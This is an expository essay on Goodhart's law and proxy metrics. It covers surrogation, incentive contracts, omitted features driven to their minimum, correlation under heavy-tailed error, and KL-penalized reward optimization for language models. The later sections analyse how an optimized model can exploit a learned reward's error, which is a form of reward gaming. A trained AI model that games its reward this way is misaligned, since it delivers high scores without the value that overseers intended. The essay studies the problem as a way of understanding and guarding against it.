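Management accounting has a related idea called surrogation, in which managers forget what a measure represents and act as if it were the thing itself. For example, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction may come to treat the survey score as customer satisfaction.

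In 2012, Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler published an experiment on how pay affects surrogation, the tendency to favour a measure of a strategy over the strategy itself. They compared paying managers on one measure with paying them on several. Managers tended to favour the measure even when doing so worked against the strategy, and incentive pay made the tendency stronger. It persisted when the experimenters removed the incentive, and when they changed it so that maximizing the measure meant giving up money. Managers who only wanted money would have switched in that last case. Paying managers on several measures reduced the extra surrogation that came with incentives, which is some evidence that a broader metric helps.

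Surrogation and value capture can look the same from outside. A surrogating manager has confused the measure with the goal, but he may still care about the goal. If someone shows him that the survey score is rising while customers are getting angrier, he has a reason to change course. A captured manager could understand this and still prefer the score. Better information may therefore cure surrogation but not value capture. Application capture is a borderline case, because the person still endorses the old goal but no longer applies it.

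In a 2013 follow-up study, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers who helped to select a strategy were less prone to surrogation. Taking part only in the deliberation didn't seem to have the same effect. But a group that chooses its own targets can still leave out part of what it values. Nguyen gives a lightly fictionalized example in which humanities staff at his university agreed to push for 5% more faculty posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to push for creative work, but the group left it out because they had no measure of creativity that successive representatives could track.

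### Thick models of value

If institutions keep simplifying what people value, one remedy is to give them a representation that preserves more of it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value" for this purpose, both in AI systems and in the institutions around them.

They object first to preference orderings, which rank outcomes, and utility functions, which give each outcome a number, because neither records why someone prefers one outcome to another. A person who puts her career before her relationships gets the same ranking whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others, and compulsive scrolling looks like a preference for scrolling. They also object to values written as plain text, because an instruction to "be helpful" doesn't settle whether an AI system should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

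A thick model adds rules about what can count as a value or a norm and how values relate to one another. Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of rule, which a model can combine:

- **Content or format:** a value might have to be part of living well, which excludes mere means such as acquiring wealth.
- **Connection to practice:** a norm might count only if a community actually accepts it or uses it to cooperate.
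- **Fitness:** a value might have to be beneficial from many standpoints, as honesty tends to be.
- **Improvement:** a new value might have to correct an error or omission in an older one, or explain when each of two conflicting values should take priority.

They compare these rules to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without deciding what they say.

Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method developed by Oliver Klingefjord and others. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they considered things like whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by following one value instead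 of another in that situation. These judgements form a graph, from which an algorithm selects the wisest values. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

Edelman and colleagues claim that thick models would be harder to distort, represent shared values better, and carry over better to new situations. The 89% figure doesn't directly support any of these claims, since people can find a procedure fair even if its results are inaccurate or easy to manipulate. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and leave open whether values elicited this way can reliably guide an AI agent as its users would want.

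Thick models require moral judgement to decide what is part of living well and what is only a means to it. Yet their proponents criticise repairs to preference models, such as excluding choices made under addiction, for depending on moral judgements from outside the model. Thick models leave the metric designer with the same problem that Elstein and Hurka's analyses do, but they make the judgement explicit, so people can argue with it.

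A thick model is still a proxy once a system optimizes it. To choose between two replies to the girl, a system has to use the reasons in the graph to rank them. That ranking may be much better than one based on clicks, but it comes from particular people who thought about particular cases, and an optimizer can find replies that none of them considered. Because the model keeps the reasons, people can trace a bad reply to the value behind it and dispute that value. This works only if somebody checks, and if the system hasn't already changed what that person values.

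One of Edelman and colleagues' own proposals shows how that could happen. They suggest that an AI intermediary could negotiate for thousands of customers and pay companies according to how much they contribute to the customers' flourishing, as expressed in the customers' own values. A company that makes AI assistants could then earn more by serving those values well, or by steering its customers towards values that are cheaper to serve. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question what kind of assessment could measure such benefits and resist manipulation.

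## What happens to the parts of a goal that a metric leaves out?

Almost every metric leaves out something that the goal depends on, because nobody thought of it or nobody knows how to measure it. This can be harmless, as when a school whose budget depends on reading scores goes on teaching music as well as before. But if spending some of the music hours on reading could raise scores, the head teacher has a reason to cut them, and music teaching will probably get worse even though nobody wanted it to.

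### Paying for what can be measured

Economists treat this as a problem between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it for pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying American teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to make time for the basic skills tested, and thought a fixed wage would be better.

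In the model, a teacher splits her effort between basic skills, which a test records with some random error, and higher-order thinking, which no test records. She enjoys some of her work, so she teaches a certain amount of both for a fixed wage. If the district adds a bonus for test scores, she puts more effort into basic skills. She also puts less into higher-order thinking if the two are substitutes, meaning that doing more of one makes the other more costly to her, as when both use the same hours. If she doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for each unit of effort on basic skills is

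*bonus* = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ is what another unit of effort on basic skills is worth to the district, *B*₂ is the same for higher-order thinking, and *d* is how much effort on higher-order thinking she drops for each unit she adds to basic skills. Suppose *B*₁ is 1 and *B*₂ is 2. If she drops nothing, the best bonus is 1. If she drops 0.3 units, it is 0.4, and if she drops half a unit, it is zero. Beyond that, the formula gives a negative bonus, a penalty for good scores. A teacher can usually lower her pupils' scores at no cost to herself, so in practice the district would do best to pay no bonus, even if the test measured basic skills perfectly. When the two kinds of teaching support each other, *d* is negative and the bonus should be higher than 1.

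Random error lowers the best bonus further if the teacher dislikes risk, because the district has to compensate her for pay that depends partly on luck.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an agent who cares only about her total effort. She will happily work forty hours for a fixed wage and divide them however the principal likes. If one task then earns even a small bonus, she moves all her time to that task. When the work is worthless without the other task, a fixed wage is therefore best, whatever her attitude to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. A homeowner also wants care and courtesy, which she can't measure. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their contracts often do reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom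 mention that homeowners' repeated design changes may be another reason for the difference. The result is so extreme because this agent doesn't care how she divides her time, whereas a teacher who loves discussing books would need more than a small bonus to stop.

Fast-food chains fit the same theory. At the time, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee also gains from the long-term value of her restaurant, so she has a reason not to run it down to raise this month's sales. A salaried manager given the same share of sales wouldn't have that reason. The theory explains a pattern that was already known, so this isn't a test of it, but the pattern would be hard to explain if stronger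 rewards were always better.

### Distortion as an angle

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. Distortion can be shown geometrically. Suppose a district values reading and reasoning lessons equally. On a graph with reading on one axis and reasoning on the other, an arrow from (0, 0) to (1, 1) represents what the district values, and an arrow from (0, 0) to (1, 0) represents a metric that records only reading. The angle between the arrows is 45 degrees, and Baker's index is the cosine of that angle, about 0.71. A cosine of 1 means no distortion, and a cosine of 0 means the metric rewards nothing the district values.

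*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that if the agent doesn't mind risk, the squared cosine of the angle between the metric and the goal is the share of the best possible surplus that the principal can get by using the metric. The surplus is the value of the work minus what the effort costs the agent. For example, if the cost of each kind of lesson is half the square of the effort put into it, the ideal is one unit of effort on each, which produces a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. A teacher with a bonus of *s* for reading puts *s* units into reading and none into reasoning, so the surplus is *s* − *s*²/2. The highest this can be is 0.5, when *s* is 1. That is half the best possible surplus, which matches the squared cosine of 45 degrees.

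In this version, a metric improves steadily as it covers more. If five activities are equally valuable and the metric records three of them, the principal can get 60% of the surplus. The other two receive no extra effort, but they don't get worse, because effort on one activity doesn't make effort on another harder.

Budde's more general formula allows activities to interact. Let *a* be the effort on reading and *b* the effort on reasoning, both measured from what the teacher would do without a bonus. If the total cost is *a*² + *b*² + *ab*, more of one activity makes the other harder, and the reading score now yields only a quarter of the best surplus. The teacher responds to the bonus by teaching less reasoning than before. If the cost is *a*² + *b*² − *ab*, each activity makes the other easier, and the share rises to three quarters. The metric and the goal are 45 degrees apart in both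 cases. Budde concludes that the angle that matters is the one between the effort the metric produces and the best effort. We therefore can't judge how harmful an omission is from the metric and the goal alone.

Noise can also make a less distorted metric the worse choice. When activities are independent, Budde multiplies the squared cosine by a second factor, which falls as the metric gets noisier or the agent becomes more risk-averse. For example, a test of both subjects with no distortion but a factor of 0.4 yields 40% of the best surplus, less than the 50% from a noiseless reading test.

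### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an optimizer pursues an incomplete metric for as long as it can. The paper describes the world as a list of features, such as how well children read and how much music they know. More of any feature is better, but every feature uses limited resources. Each feature also has a minimum value. The metric rises with every feature it includes and does not depend on the others.

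They prove that if the optimizer settles on a state where the proxy is as high as possible, every omitted feature is at its lower bound. Suppose the proxy measures reading but not music, and the optimizer has settled on a state that still has some music. It could raise the proxy by cutting the music slightly and spending the freed resources on reading, so the proxy can't be as high as possible until there is no music left to cut.

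The proof doesn't require the optimizer to dislike music, or even to know that anyone cares about it. It depends on the limit on resources, because without one the optimizer could improve reading and leave music alone. It also depends on three less obvious assumptions, any of which can fail in a real school:

- Cutting the omitted feature has to free something. A teacher's politeness costs the school little, so the school gains little by reducing it.
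- What it frees has to be useful for the recorded features. If a donor pays for a violin teacher and won't pay for anything else, cutting the violin lessons does nothing for reading.
- The omitted feature can't be something that the recorded features need. Tired children read badly, so a school that cares only about reading scores still has a reason to let them sleep.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a state may not be bad even if every feature the metric omits is at its minimum. For example, a charity whose metric counts meals delivered but omits office size can deliver more meals by moving to smaller offices, and its donors may want it to.

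### When the goal ends up worse off

Neth gives an example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, in which the true value is *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a true value of 6.64. Suppose beauty is too hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. The proxy is highest at about (4.25, 0), where the true value is also 4.25.

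If we start from (3, 3), there are some spare resources. An optimizer that uses these first and then trades beauty for happiness would go through the following states:

| Happiness *x* (the proxy) | Beauty *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, the true value rises with the proxy. Then the optimizer trades one unit of beauty for 0.42 units of happiness, the next for 0.17, and the last for 0.08. The returns shrink because each further unit of happiness takes twice as much to produce as the one before. Even the last trade raises the proxy, which doesn't count beauty, but the true value ends 1.75 lower than it started. This is a case of proxy failure, in which raising the metric eventually harms the goal.

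If we start from (2, 2) instead, the true value is only 4, and maximizing the proxy raises it slightly, to 4.25. Stopping at (4, 2) would have given a true value of 6, but even maximizing the proxy is better than doing nothing. A thin metric can therefore be useful in a place that is doing badly enough.

Neth defines two kinds of loss to separate these comparisons. Ideal proxy loss is the true value of the best possible state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. Here it is about 2.40, wherever we start. Actual proxy loss is the true value of the starting state minus that of the final state, so it is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). The ideal loss is the most true value we should be willing to give up to find and pursue the true goal. If we give up 2, we end up with 4.64, which is better than the proxy's 4.25. If we have to give up 3, we are better off with the proxy.

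Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition for proxy failure, which Neth calls Compactness. It sets aside the lower bounds and requires that, for any level of true value, the states that are within the resource limit and worth at least that much form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is worth less than the chosen level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage, provided that the lower bounds are low enough. In Neth's example, happiness can never exceed 4.32, so maximizing it would leave a true value of about −5.7 if beauty could fall to −10, and about −95.7 if beauty could fall to −100.

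Neth thinks this condition is too weak because it describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low, and they may not be. The example satisfies Compactness, yet maximizing the proxy from (2, 2) does no harm because beauty can't go below zero. Neth also thinks the condition is too strong because it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose we map the true value onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the proxy still leads to (4.25, 0), but Compactness now fails. A condition for proxy failure presumably shouldn't depend on the choice of scale.

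Neth proposes two replacements. Let *u* be the true value, *S* the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and the lower bounds, *s*₀ the starting state, and *b*ₖ the lower bound of feature *k*.

Minimal Balance holds if the best states all include more than the minimum of something the proxy omits:

*for every s in S that maximizes u, some omitted feature k has s*ₖ > *b*ₖ

Maximizing the proxy reduces every omitted feature to its minimum, so it can't lead to a best state when Minimal Balance holds, and the ideal proxy loss is positive. Minimal Balance fails when an omitted feature isn't worth its cost. Neth describes a variation of the example in which the omitted feature costs eight times as much and the recorded feature counts twice as much. The best state then has none of the omitted feature, and maximizing the proxy leads to that state.

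Actual Balance is stronger. It holds if the starting state has more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and losing all of that feature would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved:

*for some omitted feature k, s*₀ₖ > *b*ₖ, *and u(s*₀) > *u(s) for every s in S with s*ₖ = *b*ₖ

When this holds, the actual proxy loss is positive too. It holds from (3, 3), because the start is worth 6 and the best state without beauty is worth 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2). Compressing the scale changes neither of Neth's conditions, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank against the starting one.

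Actual Balance is a better guide to real cases than Compactness, but its conclusion takes little mathematics to reach. If no improvement elsewhere could make up for losing a feature entirely, and maximizing the proxy loses it entirely, then maximizing the proxy obviously makes things worse. The difficult question is whether the first claim is true. Neth finds it plausible for a university department that counts publications, because no number of papers would make up for their having no significance. It is less plausible for a school district where hardly any children can read, which might gladly accept the loss of its music lessons if reading scores rose enough.

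### What the model leaves out

The results describe only where the optimizer ends up, not how long it takes to get there or how much good it does on the way. Neth says that answering those questions would require stronger assumptions about how the optimizer moves. A head teacher who changes jobs after three years may never get beyond the second row of the table. Neth's remedies include stopping or changing the proxy when things begin to get worse, but someone has to notice the decline first.

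The model also leaves out uncertainty. Neth sketches a way to include it by treating each feature as an expected amount, but the true value then can't depend on how the features vary together. For example, a district may care whether the children who miss out on music are the same ones who miss out on reading, and this version of the model can't represent that concern.

The model also leaves out strategic behaviour. It has one optimizer and a proxy that records its features accurately, so nobody cheats or resists. In 1989, according to Holmstrom and Milgrom, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography students answers to the statewide tests of basic skills. This could raise their scores without her moving any effort from creative thinking to basic skills. Cheating like this can make a metric fail much sooner than the model suggests, while parents who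 complain about the loss of music can delay or prevent the failure.

Simulations give some idea of how often optimizing an imperfect proxy makes the true reward decline. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents on simple tasks, such as crossing a grid, while gradually increasing the optimization pressure. Like Baker, they measured the gap between the proxy and the true reward as an angle. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, an effect they call "common (albeit not universal)". They made their proxies by blending the true reward with a random one rather than by leaving features out, so the figure doesn't measure how often an omission does harm. The results do suggest that an imperfect proxy and a strong optimizer aren't always enough to produce a decline.

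### Recording one more feature

Adding a missing feature to a metric may not prevent harm if the metric still omits others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content, whose true value is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of the features' squares can't exceed 100. They simulated an optimizer that maximizes two of the four, and with every possible pair the true value eventually fell below where it started.

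To see what recording a third feature would change, suppose that no feature can go below zero and that the site starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a true value of 16. The metric is the sum of the features it records, which start with revenue and expand to include the others in the order listed.

| Features recorded | Level of each recorded feature | Level of each omitted feature | Final true value | Change from the start |
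|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | −6.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 | +1.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | none omitted | 20.0 | +4.0 |

Each added feature improves the final result, and the third turns a loss into a gain. A thicker metric is therefore better here, even against an optimizer that never stops. But community well-being still falls from 6 to 0 in every row except the last, because adding diversity to the metric protects only diversity. A site that judged the three-feature metric by its total would be right to call it a success, but people who cared mainly about the community would disagree.

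This example also shows that proxy failure doesn't require Actual Balance. When the metric records two features, the site ends up worse off because it loses both diversity and well-being. Losing either one alone could be worth it, since the best state without any well-being is worth 17.3, more than the 16 at the start, and the same is true of diversity. So optimizing a metric that omits several features can do harm by losing them all at once, even if none of them is essential.

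The improvement in the table depends on how the features combine. If the true value were their product, the site would start at 144 and could reach 625 if the metric recorded all four. If the metric recorded only three, the value would end at zero, the same as if it recorded one. For a goal like that, adding features to the metric doesn't improve the final value until all of them are included.

The effect of recording another feature also depends on the weights. When the true value is a sum and the metric gives each recorded feature its correct weight, recording another feature can't make the final result worse, because the optimizer could always leave that feature at its minimum. But adding a feature with the wrong weight can make the result worse. If a district adds tidy corridors to its school ranking and gives them as much weight as reading, schools may spend some of their reading time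 sweeping.

Designers are likely to add features to a metric in order of how easy they are to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe advertising revenue as straightforward to measure, engagement quality and diversity as costly, and community well-being as extremely challenging. A site's designers are therefore likely to add well-being last, if at all. They are also least likely to notice a decline in well-being, since nobody is measuring it.

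## Does a closer correlation with the goal keep a metric reliable?

A designer rarely knows everything that her metric leaves out, so she may instead test how closely it matches the goal. If she has the goal's true value for some cases, perhaps from a slow and expensive assessment, she can calculate its correlation with the metric. The correlation is 1 when the two lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no straight-line trend. The metric with the higher correlation is often thicker and safer, but not always, because a correlation averages over the cases she checked. Most of those are ordinary, and an optimizer tends to end up with unusual ones.

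### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the statistical relationship between a metric and a goal.

The regressional effect comes from picking high scorers on a noisy metric. If a district gives a prize to the school with the best reading score among 200 schools, the winner is probably a good school that also got lucky on the test. The extremal effect occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its range, so its readings no longer predict wind damage as they do at lower speeds.

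In the causal effect, acting on a relationship changes it. For example, someone may use a model of local wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then build so many that the windmills slow the wind. The adversarial effect involves other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the reward.

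The first two effects can happen when someone only chooses among existing things. The causal effect requires the person in charge to change something, and the adversarial effect requires somebody else to respond.

A thicker metric reduces the regressional effect more dependably than the others, because recording more of the goal usually leaves a smaller error. It reduces the extremal effect only if the additions matter in extreme cases. For example, designers often drop terms from a formula because they are small in the data, and restoring them helps if they grow large later. A thicker metric reduces the causal effect when it replaces things that merely correlate with the goal with things that cause it. More accurate measurement doesn't help when an intervention changes the thing being measured, so a better gauge wouldn't stop windmills from slowing the wind. A thicker metric also leaves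 adversaries fewer ways to cheat, although a single remaining way may be enough for them.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional effect isn't really a Goodhart effect. The simplest model of the regressional effect gives this view some support.

### Ordinary noise

Suppose software scores lesson plans for a district, and each score is *M* = *G* + error, where *G* is the plan's true value. *G* follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is also normal, with mean 0 and variance σ², and is independent of *G*, so good and bad plans are equally likely to get a lucky score.

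A plan with a true value of *g* scores *m* if its error is *m* − *g*. The likelihood of that combination is proportional to

exp(−*g*²/2) × exp(−(*m* − *g*)²/(2σ²))

This is largest where *g* = (*m* − *g*)/σ², which gives *g* = *m*/(1 + σ²). As a function of *g*, the expression is another bell curve, so its peak is also its average:

*expected goal at score m* = *m*/(1 + σ²)

If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, its variance is 0.25 and each point of score corresponds on average to 0.8 points of true value. If the standard deviation is 2, the variance is 4 and each point corresponds to 0.2. A plan that scores 5 therefore has an average true value of 4 under the first metric and 1 under the second.

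That comparison overstates the precise metric's advantage, because only about one plan in 250,000 scores at least 5 on it, compared with about one in 80 on the noisy metric. A fairer comparison takes the top scorer on each metric from the same number of plans. The top scorer's expected value is then the expected value of the best plan available multiplied by the metric's correlation with the goal, which equals 1/√(1 + σ²). Among 1,000 plans, the best is worth 3.24 on average. The top scorer is worth an average of 2.90 on the precise metric, which has a correlation of 0.89, and 1.45 on the noisy one, which has a correlation of 0.45.

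*Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses a model of the same kind to show that part of any gain in the top score is noise, and that this part grows without limit as the number of plans increases. The real improvement also grows without limit, and with the smaller error it is 80% of the gain however many plans there are. In this model, a higher score always predicts a better plan, so a metric is always more reliable when it correlates more closely with the goal.

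### A rare error

The next two metrics have different kinds of error. Metric A equals the true value exactly, except that a bug adds 10 points to one plan in 1,000, chosen at random. The variance of this error is 100 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.1, so the metric's correlation with the true value is about 0.95. Metric B has normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and a correlation of about 0.45. By correlation, A is clearly better. The table shows the expected true value of the plan with the top score on each metric.

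| Plans to choose from | Chance that the bug affects any | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 | 1.45 |
| 2,500 | 92% | 0.88 | 1.56 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.50 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | virtually certain | 3.24 | 2.17 |

Metric A does better with up to a few hundred plans, then gets worse as more are added. A bonus of 10 points is much larger than the differences between plans, so an affected plan almost always wins. Since the bug affects plans at random, a single affected plan is worth 0 on average. With 1,000 plans, there is a 37% chance that the bug affects none of them and the best plan wins, but otherwise the winner is usually mediocre.

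Metric A recovers because the bug gives every affected plan the same 10 points, so the affected plan with the highest true value wins. Among 10,000 plans, the bug affects about ten, and the winner is the best of those ten. Among a million, it affects about 1,000. Searching the other 99.9% doesn't improve the result, so the winner is worth 3.24, which is what a perfect metric would find among 1,000 plans.

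The recovery depends on every affected plan getting the same bonus. If the bonuses varied enormously, the plan with the largest bonus would win. The recovery also depends on nobody controlling the bug, since someone who learned to trigger it could win with any plan.

A test of metric A may easily miss the problem. If the designer checks 100 plans, there is a 90% chance that the bug affects none of them, in which case she measures a correlation of exactly 1. With only those 100 plans, she can't locate the breaking point in advance. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can do so for general-purpose AI systems. This doesn't hold for all metrics, because someone who knew about the bug in metric A could calculate the table.

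A correlation can also be high because two measures share the same errors. If a district gives children its quick test and its slow assessment on the same morning, noise from building work may lower both results. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026), a paper on selecting proxies for a main metric, notes that the observed correlation rises when true effects move together and also when sampling errors do. Choosing a proxy for its high correlation can therefore favour one whose errors merely coincide with the main metric's.

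### Heavy-tailed errors

The varied bonuses that would prevent metric A's recovery have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Under a power law in which an error larger than *x* has probability 1/*x*³, an error above 20 is only eight times rarer than one above 10. If errors are normally distributed, one above 10 standard deviations is tens of quadrillions of times rarer than one above 5.

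*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens when someone keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction of scorers. It first assumes that the metric's error is independent of the goal. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between metric and goal among the top scorers goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises and then levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, the expected goal rises, then falls back to where it would be with no selection. The paper plots this last case with an error whose standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, and the expected goal still falls even though the overall correlation is above 0.99999.

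With power-law error, the metric and the goal can also become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Suppose the cutoff is a score of 10. A worthless item needs an error of at least 10 to reach it, while an item with a goal value of 1 needs only 9. Under a power law, the expected overshoot beyond the cutoff is proportional to the error needed. With the exponent from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plot, it is two thirds of that error. Worthless items that pass the cutoff therefore score about 16.7 on average, while the better ones score 16. Raising the cutoff above 10 then favours the worthless items, because they passed with larger errors.

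El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive from this a rough limit on selection. If the correlation is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, we can select down to roughly the top half, and with 0.99, the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits would be far too strict for normally distributed error, and they can also be too strict when the goal has a heavy tail of its own. In one example where both the goal and the error follow power laws, the harm begins only at about one item in four million, although the noise-to-signal ratio is again 1/256. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the metric remains excellent under any amount of selection, because the highest scores mostly come from extremely good items.

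When a metric's error is independent of true quality, selecting on the metric can't do worse on average than choosing at random. A better item needs less luck to pass any cutoff, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Strict selection may still do worse than mild selection.

### When the error depends on the goal

In practice, a metric's error often depends on the goal. Suppose a school's metric includes reading scores but not music. If the school cuts music to raise reading scores, the metric may rise while the true value falls, so the error grows as the goal gets worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that such dependence can make the damage unlimited. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. As selection on the metric gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without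 limit.

They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has shown them. The metric underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest metric had a true value of 986, while the best version available had a true value of 56,539. This is a toy model, but it shows that a metric with a mistake about feedback can correlate closely with the goal and still be a poor way to choose the best version.

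*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and defines four possible outcomes of increasingly strict selection.

| Outcome | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The metric and the goal stay positively correlated among top scorers, and the expected goal rises to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation among top scorers falls to zero, but the expected goal still rises to its maximum |
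| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

In the 2024 paper, "strong" meant a negative correlation among top scorers, which is a milder condition than the new one. Under the new definitions, a goal that falls back to its average is a weak case. The labels also describe only the limit as the cutoff rises. Metric A does badly with 2,500 plans but still counts as "no Goodhart", because with a high enough cutoff nearly all the plans that pass have the same 10-point bonus and the metric ranks them correctly.

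When the goal and the error are jointly normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence doesn't change the outcome from benign, as long as the goal varies more than the error. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance (a measure of how they move together), the expected goal among items scoring above a high cutoff *m* is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

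With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, this gives the same slope as before, 1/(1 + σ²). If the error varies more than the goal, a sufficiently negative covariance reverses the slope. For example, with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, true value falls by 0.25 points on average for each extra point of score. But the overall correlation is then about −0.35, so an ordinary check would reveal the problem. In the jointly normal case, the correlation describes extreme items as well as ordinary ones, but it is hard to know whether the real distribution has this shape.

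In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the goal is always positive and averages 1, and the error has a heavy tail in which the largest errors tend to occur on the worst items. As the cutoff rises, the expected goal of the items above it falls to zero. A lighter tail makes it fall faster, because a large error then occurs only when the goal is even smaller. So when the error depends on the goal, a lighter tail isn't always safer.

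A closer correlation can delay the failure in this example until selection is much stricter, but it doesn't prevent it. If we set the smallest possible error to 0.1 and the paper's tail parameter to 5, the correlation between metric and goal is about 0.999. The top one in a million items by the metric then have an expected goal value of nearly 15. The top one in eight billion have an expected goal value close to zero, since almost all of them were selected because of error.

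### Penalties for straying from a starting point

If a metric is reliable for ordinary behaviour, one remedy is to penalize the optimizer for behaving unusually. AI developers often do this when they train a language model on a reward estimated from human preferences. Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model's original policy (its rule for choosing outputs). The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new policy *P* and an original policy *Q* is the sum of *P*(*x*) × log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) over all outputs *x*.

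*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about this method. The encouraging one is that the best policy's expected true value grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. This result assumes that the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, that the true value has no upper limit, and that the reward has a continuous distribution.

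The other result applies when the reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy and has a finite mean. It also assumes that each word the model chooses is added to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Under these conditions, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy. If the true value is light-tailed, such policies end up no better than the original as the divergence approaches zero. This result doesn't require independence.

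For example, suppose the original policy produces an output with a reward above *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A new policy produces such an output with probability 10/*t* and otherwise behaves the same. Its expected reward is higher by at least about 10. If *t* is 1,000, it produces these outputs 1% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.15. If *t* is a million, it produces them once in 100,000 times and the divergence is only about 0.0003, so the penalty almost disappears while the gain in reward remains. Nearly all of the new policy's outputs are still ordinary, so true value barely improves. If the reward were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 50.

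Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic", although the policy is only about as good as the one the developer started with. They prove that such policies exist but not that training will find them, and they think training would more likely move far from the original policy. Limiting the reward would rule these policies out, but it can cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading system with a capped reward has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. The two reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, so they suspect that experiments with learned rewards still find declines because error and true value are dependent.

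Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a metric's error depends on the true value. The true value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The metric is exact except for items between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of true value. When the cutoff is high, nearly all the items that pass are ordinary ones with large positive errors, because exceptional items are even rarer. Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value of the passing items approaches 0 as the cutoff rises. The limit should be 1, because the items closest to 1 need the least error to pass, but they are still right that the expected true value stops improving.

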